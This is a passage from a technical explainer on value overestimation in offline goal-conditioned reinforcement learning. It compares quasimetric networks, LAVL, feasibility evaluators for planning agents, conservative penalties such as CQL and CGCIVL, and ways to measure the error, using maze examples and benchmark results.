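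This is a lower limit on the value, but preventing overestimation requires an upper limit. The recordings can't provide one through the triangle inequality, because a recorded trip shows only that the travel time is no longer than the trip. A network that assigned every pair a distance of 0 would satisfy the triangle inequality and all of QRL's limits on recorded moves. The training objective therefore has to push distances up.

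The inequality does give an upper limit on a value when other distances are already correct. It implies d(0,10) ≥ d(0,9) − d(10,9), so if the network has learned a distance of 9 from cell 0 to cell 9 and 1 from cell 10 to cell 9, the distance from cell 0 to cell 10 must be at least 8. A leak to cell 10 would then require a leak to cell 9 as well, which probably helps to explain why GCIVL leaks less with IQE.

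But the triangle inequality also spreads errors. Cells 2 and 8 are six steps apart, with the walled-in cell X between them. If the network estimates that distance as 2, as if the robot could walk through X, then d(0,10) can be at most 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, although the true distance is 10. Bootstrapping would spread this error one recorded move at a time, while in a quasimetric network it immediately affects every route through the false shortcut.

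No chain connects 0 to Q, so the inequality allows any value of 0 or below. GCIVL's targets may leave the value too high, as in the dead-end example. QRL's objective pushes the distance up without limit, which is safe if Q is unreachable but wrong here, since the robot needs only five steps to reach it. X never appears in training, so its value depends on where the encoder places it. An encoder that interpolates between cells 2 and 8 would make X look close to both.

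Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the learned distance between two states may be small even when no short path between them has been observed. They suggest that the agent should test such pairs, which an offline agent can't do.

Wang and Isola tested distance predictions on a graph of links between 685,230 web pages. When the second page in a pair can't be reached from the first, the correct distance is infinite. For these pairs, their IQE models predicted average distances of 118 and 90, depending on how they combined the rows, compared with 60 for the best unrestricted network. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in training, the difference between 118 and infinity is negligible. But the models learned from true distances in the graph, which an offline agent doesn't have.

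### Why QRL fails with a robot arm

QRL succeeds on 84% of trials with the stitch data of the large PointMaze, compared with 12% for GCIVL. GCIVL does better on tasks with a robot arm, scoring 53% to QRL's 5% with one cube, 36% to 1% with two cubes, and 42% to 5% in the scene task.

Kang and colleagues blame QRL's objective, because QRL fails on these tasks with either network, while GCIVL still works with IQE. They don't explain how the objective fails. One possibility is that an arm and several objects rarely return to the same configuration, so the data contain few chains of transitions that limit the learned distances, and maximising those distances makes states that are really close seem far apart.

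IQE itself tended to lower GCIVL's success on the arm tasks, but this may not hold generally. With GCXVL, a related value-learning loss, IQE did better than the plain network on the two-cube task at all three settings tested (33% against 5%, 40% against 37%, and 31% against 21%), but worse at all three on the one-cube task.

### Separate embeddings for states and goals

The remedy that Kang and colleagues propose drops the triangle inequality but keeps the idea of a value as a distance. Their latent alignment network (LAN) computes

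V(s,g) = −‖φ_S(s) − φ_G(g)‖,

the negative straight-line distance between an embedding of the state and an embedding of the goal. The embeddings come from two different networks, φ_S and φ_G. Places on opposite sides of a wall can be far apart in the embedding space even though their coordinates are similar. A plain network could represent the same values, so the benefit lies in which values training tends to find.

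Because φ_S and φ_G differ, V(s,g) and V(g,s) can differ too, and LAN doesn't have to obey the triangle inequality. It does obey a longer one, which follows from going through two intermediate embeddings:

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,g′) + d(s′,g′) + d(s′,g).

Real travel times can violate this, because the middle trip runs in the wrong direction. In the four-state example, s1 leads to g1 in two steps and to the dead end s3 in one. Setting s = g′ = s3, s′ = s1 and g = g1 gives d(s3,g1) ≤ 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If LAN fits the known pairs exactly, its estimated distance from s3 to g1 therefore can't exceed three steps, although no recorded path leads from s3 to g1. IQE would let this distance grow. The flaw matters little in a maze, where the agent can turn round, but it could matter when the agent can't undo an action.

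LAN is part of a complete method called LAVL (latent-aligned value learning), which trains it with the GCIVL loss plus a continuity term:

average of max(0, (V(s,g) − V(s′,g))² − δ²)

over recorded moves from s to s′ and random goals g. The threshold is δ = 1 + (1 − γ)|V̄|, where V̄ is the average value in the training batch. In a maze where the agent can undo each step in one step, a single step changes the correct value by at most 1, so the term penalises only jumps that shouldn't occur. It doesn't smooth out the cliff at a wall, because no recorded move crosses the wall. But a step into a real dead end should lower the value sharply, and the penalty works against that drop.

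In an ablation with three runs per setting, the term raised success on the giant PointMaze stitch data from 28% to 91%. It lowered success on the one-cube task from 79% to 66%, so LAVL does not use it for the cube and humanoid tasks. Adding it to HIQL, which has a plain value network, made almost no difference in the giant mazes.

### How much does LAVL improve success?

LAVL also uses HIQL's two policies. Kang and colleagues tested it on 22 OGBench datasets, with these success rates among the results:

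| Dataset | GCIVL | QRL | HIQL | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze giant, stitch | 0% | 50% | 0% | 95% |
| AntMaze large, stitch | 18% | 18% | 67% | 92% |
| AntMaze giant, stitch | 0% | 0% | 2% | 82% |
| HumanoidMaze giant, stitch | 0% | 0% | 3% | 80% |
| One cube | 53% | 5% | 15% | 83% |
| Two cubes | 36% | 1% | 6% | 42% |
| Three cubes | 1% | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| Scene | 42% | 5% | 38% | 88% |

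LAVL has or ties for the highest score on 20 of the 22 datasets. On the other two, it loses to OTA, which learns high-level values over multi-step jumps. OTA scores 83% to LAVL's 74% on the navigate data of the large HumanoidMaze, and 92% to 83% on that of the giant one. The two methods tie at 94% in the medium HumanoidMaze.

LAVL's comparison with the penalty method of Ke and colleagues, which also uses a quasimetric network, depends on the settings used for the penalty method. Kang and colleagues reran that method with two policies and learned subgoals on every task. Its originally published scores, which used maze coordinates or a single policy for some tasks, are higher than LAVL's on three datasets, including 98% against 87% on the stitch data of the large PointMaze.

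Several ablations show how much of the gain comes from better values. In one, Kang and colleagues replaced only the value function that guides HIQL's high-level policy, keeping its low-level value function and subgoal encoding. Success on two maze datasets rose from nearly 0% to more than 80%, so HIQL's high-level values were evidently the main obstacle on those datasets.

However, better values aren't always enough. On the navigate data of the giant AntMaze, LAN with a single policy succeeds only 1% of the time, compared with 65% for HIQL, which uses a plain value network. This may be because action values differ so little at long range. In the large AntMaze with the same kind of data, HIQL already reaches 91% and LAVL adds only a point or two, so leaky values do little harm when single recordings cover long routes.

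In mazes, having some distance structure matters more than LAN's particular design. With the continuity term at its stronger setting, LAVL reached 78% on the giant AntMaze stitch data with either LAN or IQE, and 77% with an ordinary distance that uses one embedding for both states and goals. In the giant HumanoidMaze, the ordinary distance did slightly better than LAN. LAN was clearly ahead in the giant PointMaze and the scene task, where it reached 87% and no alternative exceeded 31%.

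Part of the improvement on manipulation tasks probably has nothing to do with overestimation. GCIVL and HIQL train their values with the same loss, yet GCIVL scores 53% with one cube and HIQL 15%. In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) investigated such failures by giving low-level policies perfect subgoals on the cube tasks. The learned values rose correctly along optimal routes, but policies given goals in an encoding trained for value prediction still did much worse than policies that learned their own encoding. An encoding trained for value prediction can omit information needed to choose actions. For an agent on a line, the distance |s − g| is enough to compute the exact value but not to decide whether to go left or right.

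Kang and colleagues also measured how often values rise in the right order along expert routes. For plain networks, this rate fell as the discount factor approached 1, in some cases to about 50%, the level of random guessing, while LAN's stayed high. But values can rise in the right order along an expert route and still be too high across a wall. So the evidence for leakage comes from the maps, which don't show how large the error is.

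### Other ways to shape the values

Eik-HIQL, another extension of HIQL, regularizes the slope of the value function V to encourage it to change at a constant rate as the state changes. It is named after the eikonal equation, which describes how a wave's travel time grows with distance. Eik-HiQRL applies the same principle to a quasimetric value function. Kang and colleagues compared both methods with LAVL, using each method's best score during training. On the giant AntMaze stitch data, Eik-HIQL reached 48%, Eik-HiQRL 61% and LAVL 85%. On the one-cube task, the scores were 25%, 12% and 85%, respectively.

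QRL's guarantee requires a deterministic environment. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes temporal metric distillation to remove this restriction. The method first estimates how soon the recorded behaviour reaches each goal by contrasting true future states with others. It then uses a quasimetric network and two further constraints to shorten these estimated distances towards the optimal ones, while averaging over chance outcomes. The proof that this works assumes the dataset includes every action in every state.

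On the stitch data of the large AntMaze, the method succeeds 37% of the time, compared with about 18% for QRL and GCIVL. In the giant AntMaze, it succeeds only 3% of the time. In the PointMaze with random teleporters, it succeeds 29% of the time, compared with 9% for QRL and 44% for GCIVL, even though GCIVL tends to credit lucky outcomes to the agent's actions.

Zheng and colleagues kept a quasimetric network but trained it with targets several steps ahead in the recording, so that each update carried values further. Their method reached 35% on the stitch data of the giant AntMaze without a hierarchy of policies. In the giant HumanoidMaze it reached 26.5%, while the same network trained only with one-step targets scored 0%.

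## What does an agent do when it overvalues a goal?

The effect depends on who chooses the goal. If the user chooses it, the agent compares actions and waypoints by their value for that one goal. If the agent picks its own subgoals by value, it also compares different goals with each other and tends to pick those with the most inflated values.

### When the user sets the goal

Suppose the user sends the robot in the maze to cell 10. If V(s,10) is 30 too high in every cell, the ranking of moves stays the same and the robot still takes the right route. The robot goes wrong only if the error differs between cells, for example if the value is far too high at Q but correct at cell 4.

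The straight-line values from the last section are uneven in this way, so the robot reaches the goal from cell 5 but not from the neighbouring cell 4. In cell 5 it compares cell 4, at −4.5, with cell 6, at −4.0, then goes down to cell 6 and on to the goal. In cell 4 it compares cell 3, at −3.6, with cell 5, at −4.1. It turns left, walks to cell 0 and pushes against the wall indefinitely, although the goal was six steps away from cell 4.

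Less severe errors cause detours. In *Goal-conditioned Offline Reinforcement Learning through State Space Partitioning*, Wang, Jin and Montana (2023) plotted 100 trajectories of a four-legged robot in each of several mazes. A policy that imitated recorded actions, weighted by their learned advantage, sometimes took a wrong branch and lost time before turning back towards the goal. The paper attributes these detours to conflicting recorded routes to the same goal, so they are not proof of overestimation.

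If the user asks for X, the walled-in cell, no behaviour can succeed. With straight-line values, the robot walks to cell 2 and pushes downwards. Correct values of −100 everywhere would give it no reason to prefer any move, but they could serve as a warning that the request is impossible. The straight-line estimate of −1 in cell 2 instead suggests that the robot has almost arrived.

### When the agent picks its own subgoals

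Many agents break a long trip into parts by choosing a waypoint w, for example the one with the highest V(s,w) + V(w,g). This compares values for different goals, so an error that is the same in every state no longer cancels. A waypoint whose value is 30 too high from every state will look better than all the others.

As with the maximum over unrecorded actions, choosing the waypoint with the highest estimated value favors overestimated waypoints, even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose an agent considers 100 waypoints, each truly worth −20, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 standard deviations on average, so the highest estimate averages about −15. The agent then expects to need about 15 steps but actually needs 20. The highest estimate averages −16.9 with 10 waypoints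 and −13.5 with 1,000.

In this example the agent's choice does no harm, because all the waypoints are equally good. But if one is truly worth −16 and the other 99 are worth −20, the agent picks the good one only about a third of the time. Correlated errors do less harm. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the highest estimate among the 100 equal waypoints is about −17.5. Networks make similar errors on similar waypoints, so the example, which assumes independent errors, is close to the worst case for errors of that size.

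Unseen goals make the problem much worse because their errors are larger, so choosing the goal with the highest estimated value favours those least covered by the data. Suppose that 8 of the 100 waypoints are impossible to reach and do not appear in the recordings. The network's guesses for these 8 also average −20, but with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 8 guesses averages about −6, well above the −15 for the highest of the other 92, and the agent chooses an impossible waypoint about 95% of the time.

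How much overvaluation misleads an agent depends on where its candidate subgoals come from. HIQL learns its subgoals from recorded states, so most of them are reachable, but it can still overvalue states outside the data. An agent that generates candidates with a neural network, without this restriction, may propose subgoals it can't reach.

### Planning agents that pursue impossible targets

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making*, studied agents of this second kind. A generator proposes states to aim for, called targets, and an estimator judges how far away they are. The paper borrows the word "delusion" from psychiatry for an estimator's error that the agent cannot correct by itself. It sorts targets into three classes:

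- **G.0**: states that the agent can reach from where it is.
- **G.1**: targets that are not states of the environment at all, or that no behaviour can ever reach.
- **G.2**: real states that the agent cannot reach from its current state, though it could from another one.

In the maze, X belongs to G.1. The maze has no example of G.2 because the robot can always turn round and walk back. G.2 requires actions the agent cannot undo, or regions it can only be in if it starts there.

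To include such actions, Zhao and colleagues built a grid game called SwordShieldMonster. The agent crosses a field of randomly placed lava, collects a sword and a shield, and then reaches a monster that guards a treasure. The episode ends if the agent steps into lava or meets the monster without both items. Since the agent cannot drop an item, its states fall into four groups: neither item, only the sword, only the shield, and both. Once it holds the sword, every state without the sword is a G.2 target. A cell surrounded by lava and a generated picture of the game with no agent in it are both G.1 targets.

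The game is small enough for a computer to calculate the exact distance between any two states. The experiments used 50 training layouts of 12 × 12 cells and 1.5 million steps of interaction, with 20 independent runs. The tests used 80 new layouts, some with less lava than in training and some with more, and the agent always began far from the monster and without either item.

The main agent, Skipper, generates a set of candidate states and connects them and its current state in a graph whose edges are estimated distances. It then computes the best route and heads for the first waypoint. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that about 3% of the generator's candidates were G.1 and about 5% were G.2. Skipper keeps 24 candidates in this game, twice its usual number. If each had an independent 8% chance of being impossible, 86%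 of the sets would contain at least one impossible candidate.

Whether an impossible candidate does harm depends on the estimator. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent holds both items and the target is a state with neither. The estimator places this target close to every other state, so a route through it looks like a shortcut to the monster. The agent plans this route and sets off for a state it can never return to.

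An agent can overvalue a goal if its training relies on hindsight relabeling with later states of the same episode, because that training includes no examples of unreachable goals, however long it lasts.

Although these agents learn online, relabeling discards the target that an agent failed to reach, so the training pairs contain no record of the failure that could correct the error. In this respect the agents resemble offline ones. Unlike offline agents, however, they keep adding their own recent behaviour to memory, including visits to the places that their errors lead them to, so the results carry over to offline agents only by analogy.

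### A learned check on feasibility

Zhao and colleagues leave the generator alone and add an evaluator that learns to reject impossible targets. It learns the number of steps D(s,g) that the agent's current policy needs to get from s to g, using the update

D(s,g) ← 1 + D(s′,g),

where D(s′,g) is 0 if s′ is the target, and infinite if the episode ended in s′ without reaching it. For an impossible target, no transition ever supplies the 0, so each round of updates raises the estimate. The network outputs a probability for each number of steps up to 15 and one for everything beyond. Adding up the first few probabilities gives the chance of arriving within that many steps.

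The update resembles GCIVL's, with two differences that matter for overestimation. First, because of the cap, an estimate starting at 0 takes only 16 rounds to reach the value for "impossible", compared with several hundred for a value that must fall to −100. The drawback is that the agent can't distinguish a target 20 steps away from one it can never reach. Second, a dead end such as lava gets an infinite distance, while GCIVL leaves the last state of a recording at whatever value it already has. An offline learner couldn't simply copy this second feature, because most recordings stop when time runs out, and giving their last states an infinite distance would mark many reachable goals as impossible.

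The update works only if training includes impossible targets, so Zhao and colleagues compared several sources:

| Targets in training | Helps with | Weakness if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| States from the same episode | Short distances | Few examples of distant or impossible targets |
| States from any episode on the same layout | Long distances and G.2 | Poor estimates of short distances |
| The generator's own proposals | G.1, and G.2 if the generator proposes them | Poor estimates for reachable targets |

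None of the three sources of targets was good enough by itself. Skipper had the lowest success on new layouts of all the variants when its estimator was trained only on states from any episode, even though its estimates for G.2 targets were good. The estimates were inaccurate for nearby states, and an agent makes most of its decisions about those. The default mixture in the later experiments takes half of the targets from the same episode and a quarter from each of the other two sources.

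With the evaluator, Skipper made smaller distance errors for both kinds of impossible target, chose such targets as its next waypoint much less often, and succeeded more often on new layouts. Some of the improvement may not come from rejecting impossible targets, because the same mixture also made Skipper's estimates for distant reachable targets more accurate.

Results with a second agent, LEAP, make this caveat more important. LEAP searches for a whole sequence of subgoals, so a single impossible one spoils the plan. On the 12 × 12 layouts it failed so often that Zhao and colleagues could not analyse the results, so they moved to 8 × 8 layouts with at most three subgoals. All the mixtures improved its success, but the best one had no targets from other episodes, even though those targets help most with G.2. Zhao and colleagues think this mixture did best because it gave better estimates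 for reachable subgoals.

In a simpler game where the agent starts with both items, G.2 targets cannot occur. Skipper did well in this game even without the evaluator, which suggests that most of its trouble in SwordShieldMonster came from targeting states it could no longer return to. The evaluator helped LEAP much more in the simpler game than in SwordShieldMonster.

Impossible states can also distort the agent's values before it makes any choice. Dyna, a method from 1991, uses a learned model to imagine next states and trains its values on them, so a guessed value for an impossible state can spread to real ones. Zhao and colleagues cancelled every update where the evaluator estimated less than a 5% chance of reaching the imagined state in one step. This brought Dyna's values closer to the correct ones and improved its performance on the training layouts.

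### How can one measure the error?

A direct measure of overestimation is the signed error, the learned value minus the correct one, which is positive when the learned value is too high. The correct value is unknown in most environments, but one can form a Monte Carlo estimate of it by running a policy many times from state s towards goal g and averaging the discounted returns.

Wang, Jin and Montana compared the errors of two learned functions in two grid worlds of 16 × 16 cells. One was an ordinary goal-conditioned value function under the (0, 1) reward. The other estimated how soon the agent would reach the next region, where a region is a set of states with similar values for the final goal. Their dataset held 4,000 50-step trajectories, and they took the correct values from 1,000 trajectories of a policy that imitates the relabeled recordings. The errors for the next region had a consistently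 smaller mean and a smaller spread.

Wang, Jin and Montana conclude that the values for the next region are more robust against overestimation. This fits the idea that nearby targets are easier to judge, but part of the difference may come from the scale. Under the (0, 1) reward, a region five steps away has a correct value of about 0.95, which leaves little room for overestimation. The states and goals also came from all over the maze, so the averages include both pairs connected by a recording and pairs that are not, and we cannot tell from them how much of the error comes from unseen goals.

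A signed error also depends on the policy that defines the correct value. In an example from the same paper, the recordings contain two actions in a state s₂. One leads to the goal and is worth 0.99³ ≈ 0.970, and the other never reaches it and is worth 0. The recorded behaviour uses them equally often, so its value is about 0.485. A learned value of 0.970 is therefore 0.485 too high for the recorded behaviour but correct for the best policy. GCIVL's target is close to the value of the best policy, so comparing its estimates with returns from the recorded behaviour would make them look too high even if they were perfect.

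Averages of signed errors can also mislead because the same average can correspond to very different errors in distance. With γ = 0.99 and the (0, 1) reward, overestimating a value by 0.05 makes a goal 10 steps away look about 5 steps closer than it is, and a goal 200 steps away look about 32 steps closer.

In a small environment, dynamic programming can compute the correct values exactly, without sampling, by applying the update to every state until nothing changes. A 12 × 12 layout of SwordShieldMonster has at most 576 states, counting each cell once for each combination of items. Zhao and colleagues calculated the distances under the agent's current policy and reported the absolute error separately for the three classes of target. An absolute error does not usually show whether a distance is too long or too short, but the correct distance for impossible targets is the cap of 16, so any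 error must make them look too close. The separate figures for G.1 and G.2 are therefore a cleaner measure of overvalued goals than the grid-world averages, but the method requires an environment whose states a computer can list.

For robots with many joints, researchers often draw a map of V(s,g) over positions for one fixed goal, as Kang and colleagues did to find where values leak through walls. Such a map shows where the values have the wrong shape, but not the size of the error. It also fixes the angles and speeds of all the joints, so it leaves out most of the state.

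The most common measure, the success rate, is also the hardest to interpret. An agent that must reach eight waypoints, with a 90% chance of reaching each one, completes only 43% of its trips even if all its values are correct. An agent whose values are all 30 too high can still succeed every time.

Replacing parts of an agent with perfect ones can show which parts cause its failures. Zhao did this with Skipper in the simpler game, using exact solutions for choosing waypoints, for moving between them, or for both. With both replaced, the success rate was 100% by construction. Replacing only one showed that errors in choosing waypoints and errors in moving between them each lowered the success rate. Kang and colleagues used the same logic when they changed only HIQL's high-level value function, as did Hyeon and colleagues when they supplied perfect subgoals.

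### Is this goal misgeneralization?

An agent can fail in a new situation either by losing its competence, which is called capability misgeneralization, or by competently pursuing an unintended goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. Lauro Langosco and colleagues drew this distinction in 2022, and Zhao summarises it as the difference between how competently an agent pursues a target and whether the target is valid.

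A goal-conditioned agent can misgeneralize its goal even though the user states the goal each time, because g is only another input to the network. Training determines what the agent does with the goals in its data, and its response to any other goal depends on how the network generalizes. For example, two policies could behave identically for all 13 cells in the maze recordings, but when given R, which no recording contains, one could walk to R and the other to cell 10. Both policies fit the recordings equally well, and naming R correctly doesn't affect which one the agent has learned.

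Several of the failures described so far look alike in a table of success rates, where each counts as zero, but they belong to different kinds:

| Request | What the robot does | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| R | Walks directly to cell 10 from any start and stays | Goal misgeneralization |
| 10 | Enters the side passage and stays at Q, where the value is wrongly 0 | Goal misgeneralization, if it does so from many starts |
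| 10 | Pushes against the wall in cell 0 | Incompetence |
| 10 | Wanders, because the values hardly differ | Incompetence |

The cases differ partly in where the values peak. For the robot at the wall, V(s,10) is still highest at cell 10. Its values lead toward the right destination by the wrong route, so it gets stuck. For the robot in the side passage, the value at Q is as high as the value at the goal, so a robot that follows its values stays at Q. This second case is less clear than the first because the robot may reach cell 10 from some starts and Q from others. It then has two destinations, only one of which the user intended.

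One can test for this without access to the values by starting the agent from many places and recording where it ends up. If it takes short routes to the same wrong place from most of them, it is competent at reaching the wrong goal. If it wanders or stops at scattered places, it is failing to reach any goal consistently.

Overvalued subgoals are harder to classify. Zhao describes goal misgeneralization as a form of delusional planning, and argues that better judgements of feasibility reduce both kinds of failure because they require knowledge of the agent's own abilities and make it less likely to adopt a bad target. This description is reasonable for targets the agent adopts and then reaches. But an agent that heads for a cell surrounded by lava cannot pursue it competently to the end, and it chose the cell only as a step towards the monster. Its final goal is still the one it was given,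 so this is better described as a planning error. That changes if the agent never gives up the impossible waypoint. Skipper generates new candidates whenever it plans during a test, so it has a chance to drop a bad one, whereas an agent without an estimator has to accept whatever target its generator proposes.

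## Can training push unsupported values down without hiding real routes?

An offline agent can't discover by trial that a value is too high, but training can assume the worst wherever the data are thin. Researchers call this pessimism, or conservatism. In its general form, it subtracts an uncertainty term b from the usual target:

V(s,g) ← r(s,g) + γV(s′,g) − b

The less often the recordings contain the move from s to s′, the larger b is. Theorists often choose b = c/√n for a move that occurs n times, because the error of an average shrinks at that rate. If b is at least as large as the error, the learned value is very probably no higher than the correct one.

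The subtraction can also hide good routes that are in the recordings. With c = 1 and no discount, a ten-step route that appears once loses an extra point per step, so it looks 20 steps long. An 18-step route that appears 100 times loses only an extra 0.1 per step and looks 19.8 steps long, so the agent takes the longer route. In a deterministic environment, this caution has no benefit, because a single recording proves that a move works.

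*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys what such methods can guarantee. The data they need grows with a coefficient that measures how badly the recordings cover the target policy's behaviour. If the coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions. In the maze, the trip from 0 to Q needs the step from cell 3 into P, which no recording contains. Pessimism can keep the agent from trusting a guess about that trip, but it can't supply the missing step.

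### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to be pessimistic without counting anything. Their method, CQL, was designed for a single task, so Q has no goal. It minimises

α · (average of Q(s,a) over actions from μ) + ½ · (average of (Q(s,a) − target)² over recorded actions).

Here μ is a distribution over actions that favours those with high Q, and α sets the strength of the penalty (in CQL it has nothing to do with the mixture of goals). If Q is a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

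Q(s,a) = target − α · μ(a | s)/π_β(a | s),

where π_β(a | s) is the share of recorded moves from s that use action a. The penalty is therefore largest for actions that look attractive but rarely occur in the data. Suppose 80% of the recorded moves from a cell go right and 20% go left, and μ proposes both equally often. The penalty is then 0.625α for moving right and 2.5α for moving left.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α makes Q a lower bound on the correct value at every recorded state. The required α shrinks as the amount of data grows, and without sampling error any positive α is enough.

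Since this lowers the values of good actions too, CQL's second version also raises the average Q of recorded actions, which changes the ratio μ/π_β to μ/π_β − 1. In the example, moving right gains 0.375α and moving left loses 1.5α. The values of individual actions can end up too high, but the average over the policy's own actions is still a lower bound if μ equals the policy. The most common variant, CQL(H), replaces the average over μ with a soft maximum, log Σ exp Q(s,a), which mainly pushes down the highest values.

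The proofs assume that every action μ proposes occurs in the data. For an action never recorded in s, the ratio has a zero denominator. No squared error opposes the penalty there, so in a table the action's value would fall without limit. In a network, the value falls until lowering it starts to disturb the values of recorded actions.

CQL penalizes only actions because, as Kumar and colleagues note, ordinary offline training never uses the value of a state outside the data. This reasoning fails in goal-conditioned training because bootstrapping also uses the values of unconnected state-goal pairs.

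In the four-state example, a and a′ are both recorded moves. If they are equally common, CQL(H) brings their values closer together but cannot reverse their order, because its push disappears once the two values are equal. If a′ is rarer, a strong penalty can reverse them, but only because a′ is rare. The same penalty would also push down the value of a rare move that really leads to the goal.

### Actionable Models: a penalty on actions for every goal

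*Actionable Models* (Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues, 2021) was an early use of this idea with goals. It trained a robot arm entirely from old recordings. The arm received one camera image of the current scene and another of the desired result.

They used the (0, 1) reward, so apart from discounting, Q(s,a,g) estimates the probability of reaching g. Hindsight relabeling produces only successes, so without discounting, a network could fit them perfectly by outputting 1 for every action and goal, which is the most extreme overestimation possible.

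Their loss adds artificial failures. For a recorded action a and another action ã, it is the average of

(Q(s,a,g) − y)² + (Q(s,ã,g) − 0)²,

where y is 1 if the next state is the goal and otherwise γ times the next state's Q. The second term treats any departure from the recorded action as a failure to reach g, unless another recording shows how to recover.

In the maze, a robot going from cell 2 to cell 6 loses only two steps by moving left, but the penalty gives that move the value of a complete failure. This value is far too low, but it does no harm because the recorded move to the right still has a higher value. The penalty does cause harm on the trip from 3 to Q, where the correct move is up into P. No recording contains that move, so the penalty pushes its value towards zero.

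Most random arm movements already have low values, so penalizing them as failures teaches the network little. To choose failures, Chebotar and colleagues sample actions uniformly and then select among them with probability proportional to exp(Q), which favors actions with high Q-values. They discard samples too close to the recorded action. The selection resembles the soft maximum in CQL(H), although the two papers derive it differently.

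Penalties alone would not let the arm combine recordings, so the method adds goal chaining:

1. Cut a recording at a random point and label the first part as a success for the state where it ends.
2. Also pair this part with a random goal from the whole dataset.
3. For the random goal, use the current Q at the cut as the reward for the last transition.

If recording A is cut at cell 4 and the random goal is cell 10, the reward is the current estimated value of reaching cell 10 from cell 4. Recording B raises that estimate, and later updates carry the increase back to cell 0. Chebotar and colleagues point out that when a network estimates the values, the two recordings don't have to meet in exactly the same state.

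If no route to the random goal exists, they expect the penalty on other actions at the cut to lower the estimate. This is less certain at the end of a recording, where the target for the recorded action is its own current value and the penalty skips actions close to the recorded one. The recorded action's value then falls only if the network generalizes from more distant actions.

### What the penalty did on real robots

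The real-robot data came from more than 800,000 episodes, or about six months of continuous operation on seven robots. These episodes were left over from training on 12 ordinary tasks, with success rates from 5% to 55%, and none came from a goal-conditioned policy. The tests covered grasping a particular object, rearranging objects to within 5 cm of their targets, and placing an object in a container, with 50 trials of each.

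Q-learning with hindsight relabeling and no penalty scored 0% on all three skills. This baseline also lacked goal chaining, so the comparison changes two things at once. Results for placing an object in a container, the hardest of the three, help to separate them:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither penalty nor chaining | 0% |
| Penalty only | 8% |
| Penalty and chaining | 66% |

The penalty made learning possible, but most of the success on this longer task came from training on goals from other recordings. A penalty that made those goals appear unreachable would have eliminated that gain.

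In simulation, Chebotar and colleagues also tried to prevent overestimation with random goals alone. They labelled each recorded sequence as a failure for a goal drawn from the dataset, without penalizing any actions. The agent learned only the simplest of four tasks, and did worse on it than plain imitation. The researchers think this is because a random goal often comes from a completely different scene, so the agent can easily reject it without learning much about which action to take.

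This doesn't settle whether random goals are useful negatives in GCIVL, although it seems to count against any penalty on them. The baseline still maximised over unrecorded actions, with nothing to hold their values down, whereas GCIVL never maximises over such actions.

### CGCIVL: a penalty on random goals

Ke and colleagues built their method, conservative goal-conditioned implicit V-learning (CGCIVL), for the error in the four-state example. It adds one term to the GCIVL loss:

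GCIVL loss + η · (average of V(s,g) over recorded states s and random goals g from the dataset).

Since training minimises the sum, the new term pushes values down, with strength η. Its effect on a given pair depends on how often the main loss trains that pair. For plain squared error in a table, and up to a factor of two that η can absorb, the result is

V(s,g) = target − η · p_rand(g)/p(g | s).

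Here p_rand(g) is the probability of drawing g from the whole dataset, and p(g | s) is the probability of drawing it from the training mixture. A share α of the goals in that mixture comes from later in the same trajectory as s.

The stitch dataset for the large PointMaze has a million states, in recordings of 200 steps. When α = 0.5, p(g | s) is at least about 0.0025 for a goal later in the same recording, while p_rand(g) is one in a million, so the ratio p_rand(g)/p(g | s) is at most about 0.0004. A goal in another recording can only be sampled as a random goal, so its ratio is 1/(1 − α) = 2, at least about 5,000 times as large. The penalty therefore has little effect on pairs whose goal comes later in the same recording and applies mainly to all other pairs.

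A value also inherits the penalties further along the route, as it does other errors. Ke and colleagues prove a bound much like the one for CQL. With high probability,

learned V(s,g) ≤ correct V(s,g) − η · C(s,g) + E(s,g),

where C(s,g) is the discounted sum of the ratios along the policy's route and E(s,g) is the accumulated sampling error. If η is large enough, the learned value is a lower bound. "Correct" here refers to the policy that training is evaluating, and the proof treats V as a table.

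The published setting is η = 0.01. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a cross-trajectory pair loses 0.02 per step, which adds up to at most 2 on a scale that runs to −100. On this calculation, the penalty hardly changes a value that has a proper target. A value without a target keeps falling because nothing pulls it back up. In the four-state example, V(s3,g1) starts at 0. Once it falls below −1, move a looks better than a′, and the error at s1 disappears. This works only if training penalizes s3.

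The actual code differs from this calculation. To stabilize training, it applies the penalty to an increasing convex function of the distance. It also ignores small differences when it copies values from one network to another, so nothing counteracts the penalty within that margin. The penalty's effect may therefore be much stronger than one would expect from η = 0.01.

### Why real routes go down too

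The penalty does not test whether a route exists. *Dual Advantage Fields* describes it as acting on pairs likely to be unreachable, and notes that the method depends on identifying or regularizing such pairs correctly. But the loss samples goals uniformly from the dataset. In the maze, 0 to 10 and 0 to Q are both cross-trajectory pairs, so they have the same ratio, even though recordings A and B can be combined into a route to cell 10.

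Ke and colleagues prove that for any η there is some α at which cross-trajectory pairs have lower values than in-trajectory pairs, by any chosen margin and regardless of the actual distances. A goal five steps away in another trajectory could therefore rank below one 150 steps away in the same trajectory.

The proof relies on the ratio 1/(1 − α) becoming large as α approaches 1. But as α approaches 1, training hardly ever uses goals from other recordings, and stitching needs those goals. For stitch data, Ke and colleagues set α to 0.5, where the ratio is only 2. The proof therefore establishes that a clear separation is possible, but doesn't establish one at the setting they use for stitching, the problem that motivated the method.

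One could instead first identify which random goals are reachable. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* trains a classifier with in-trajectory pairs as positive examples and random pairs as unlabelled ones, then more often samples goals that seem reachable. The classifier takes the learned Q as input and deliberately errs towards accepting too many goals. Using it to decide which goals to penalize would be risky, because an inflated Q makes an unreachable goal look reachable.

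### Restoring connected pairs with a quasimetric network

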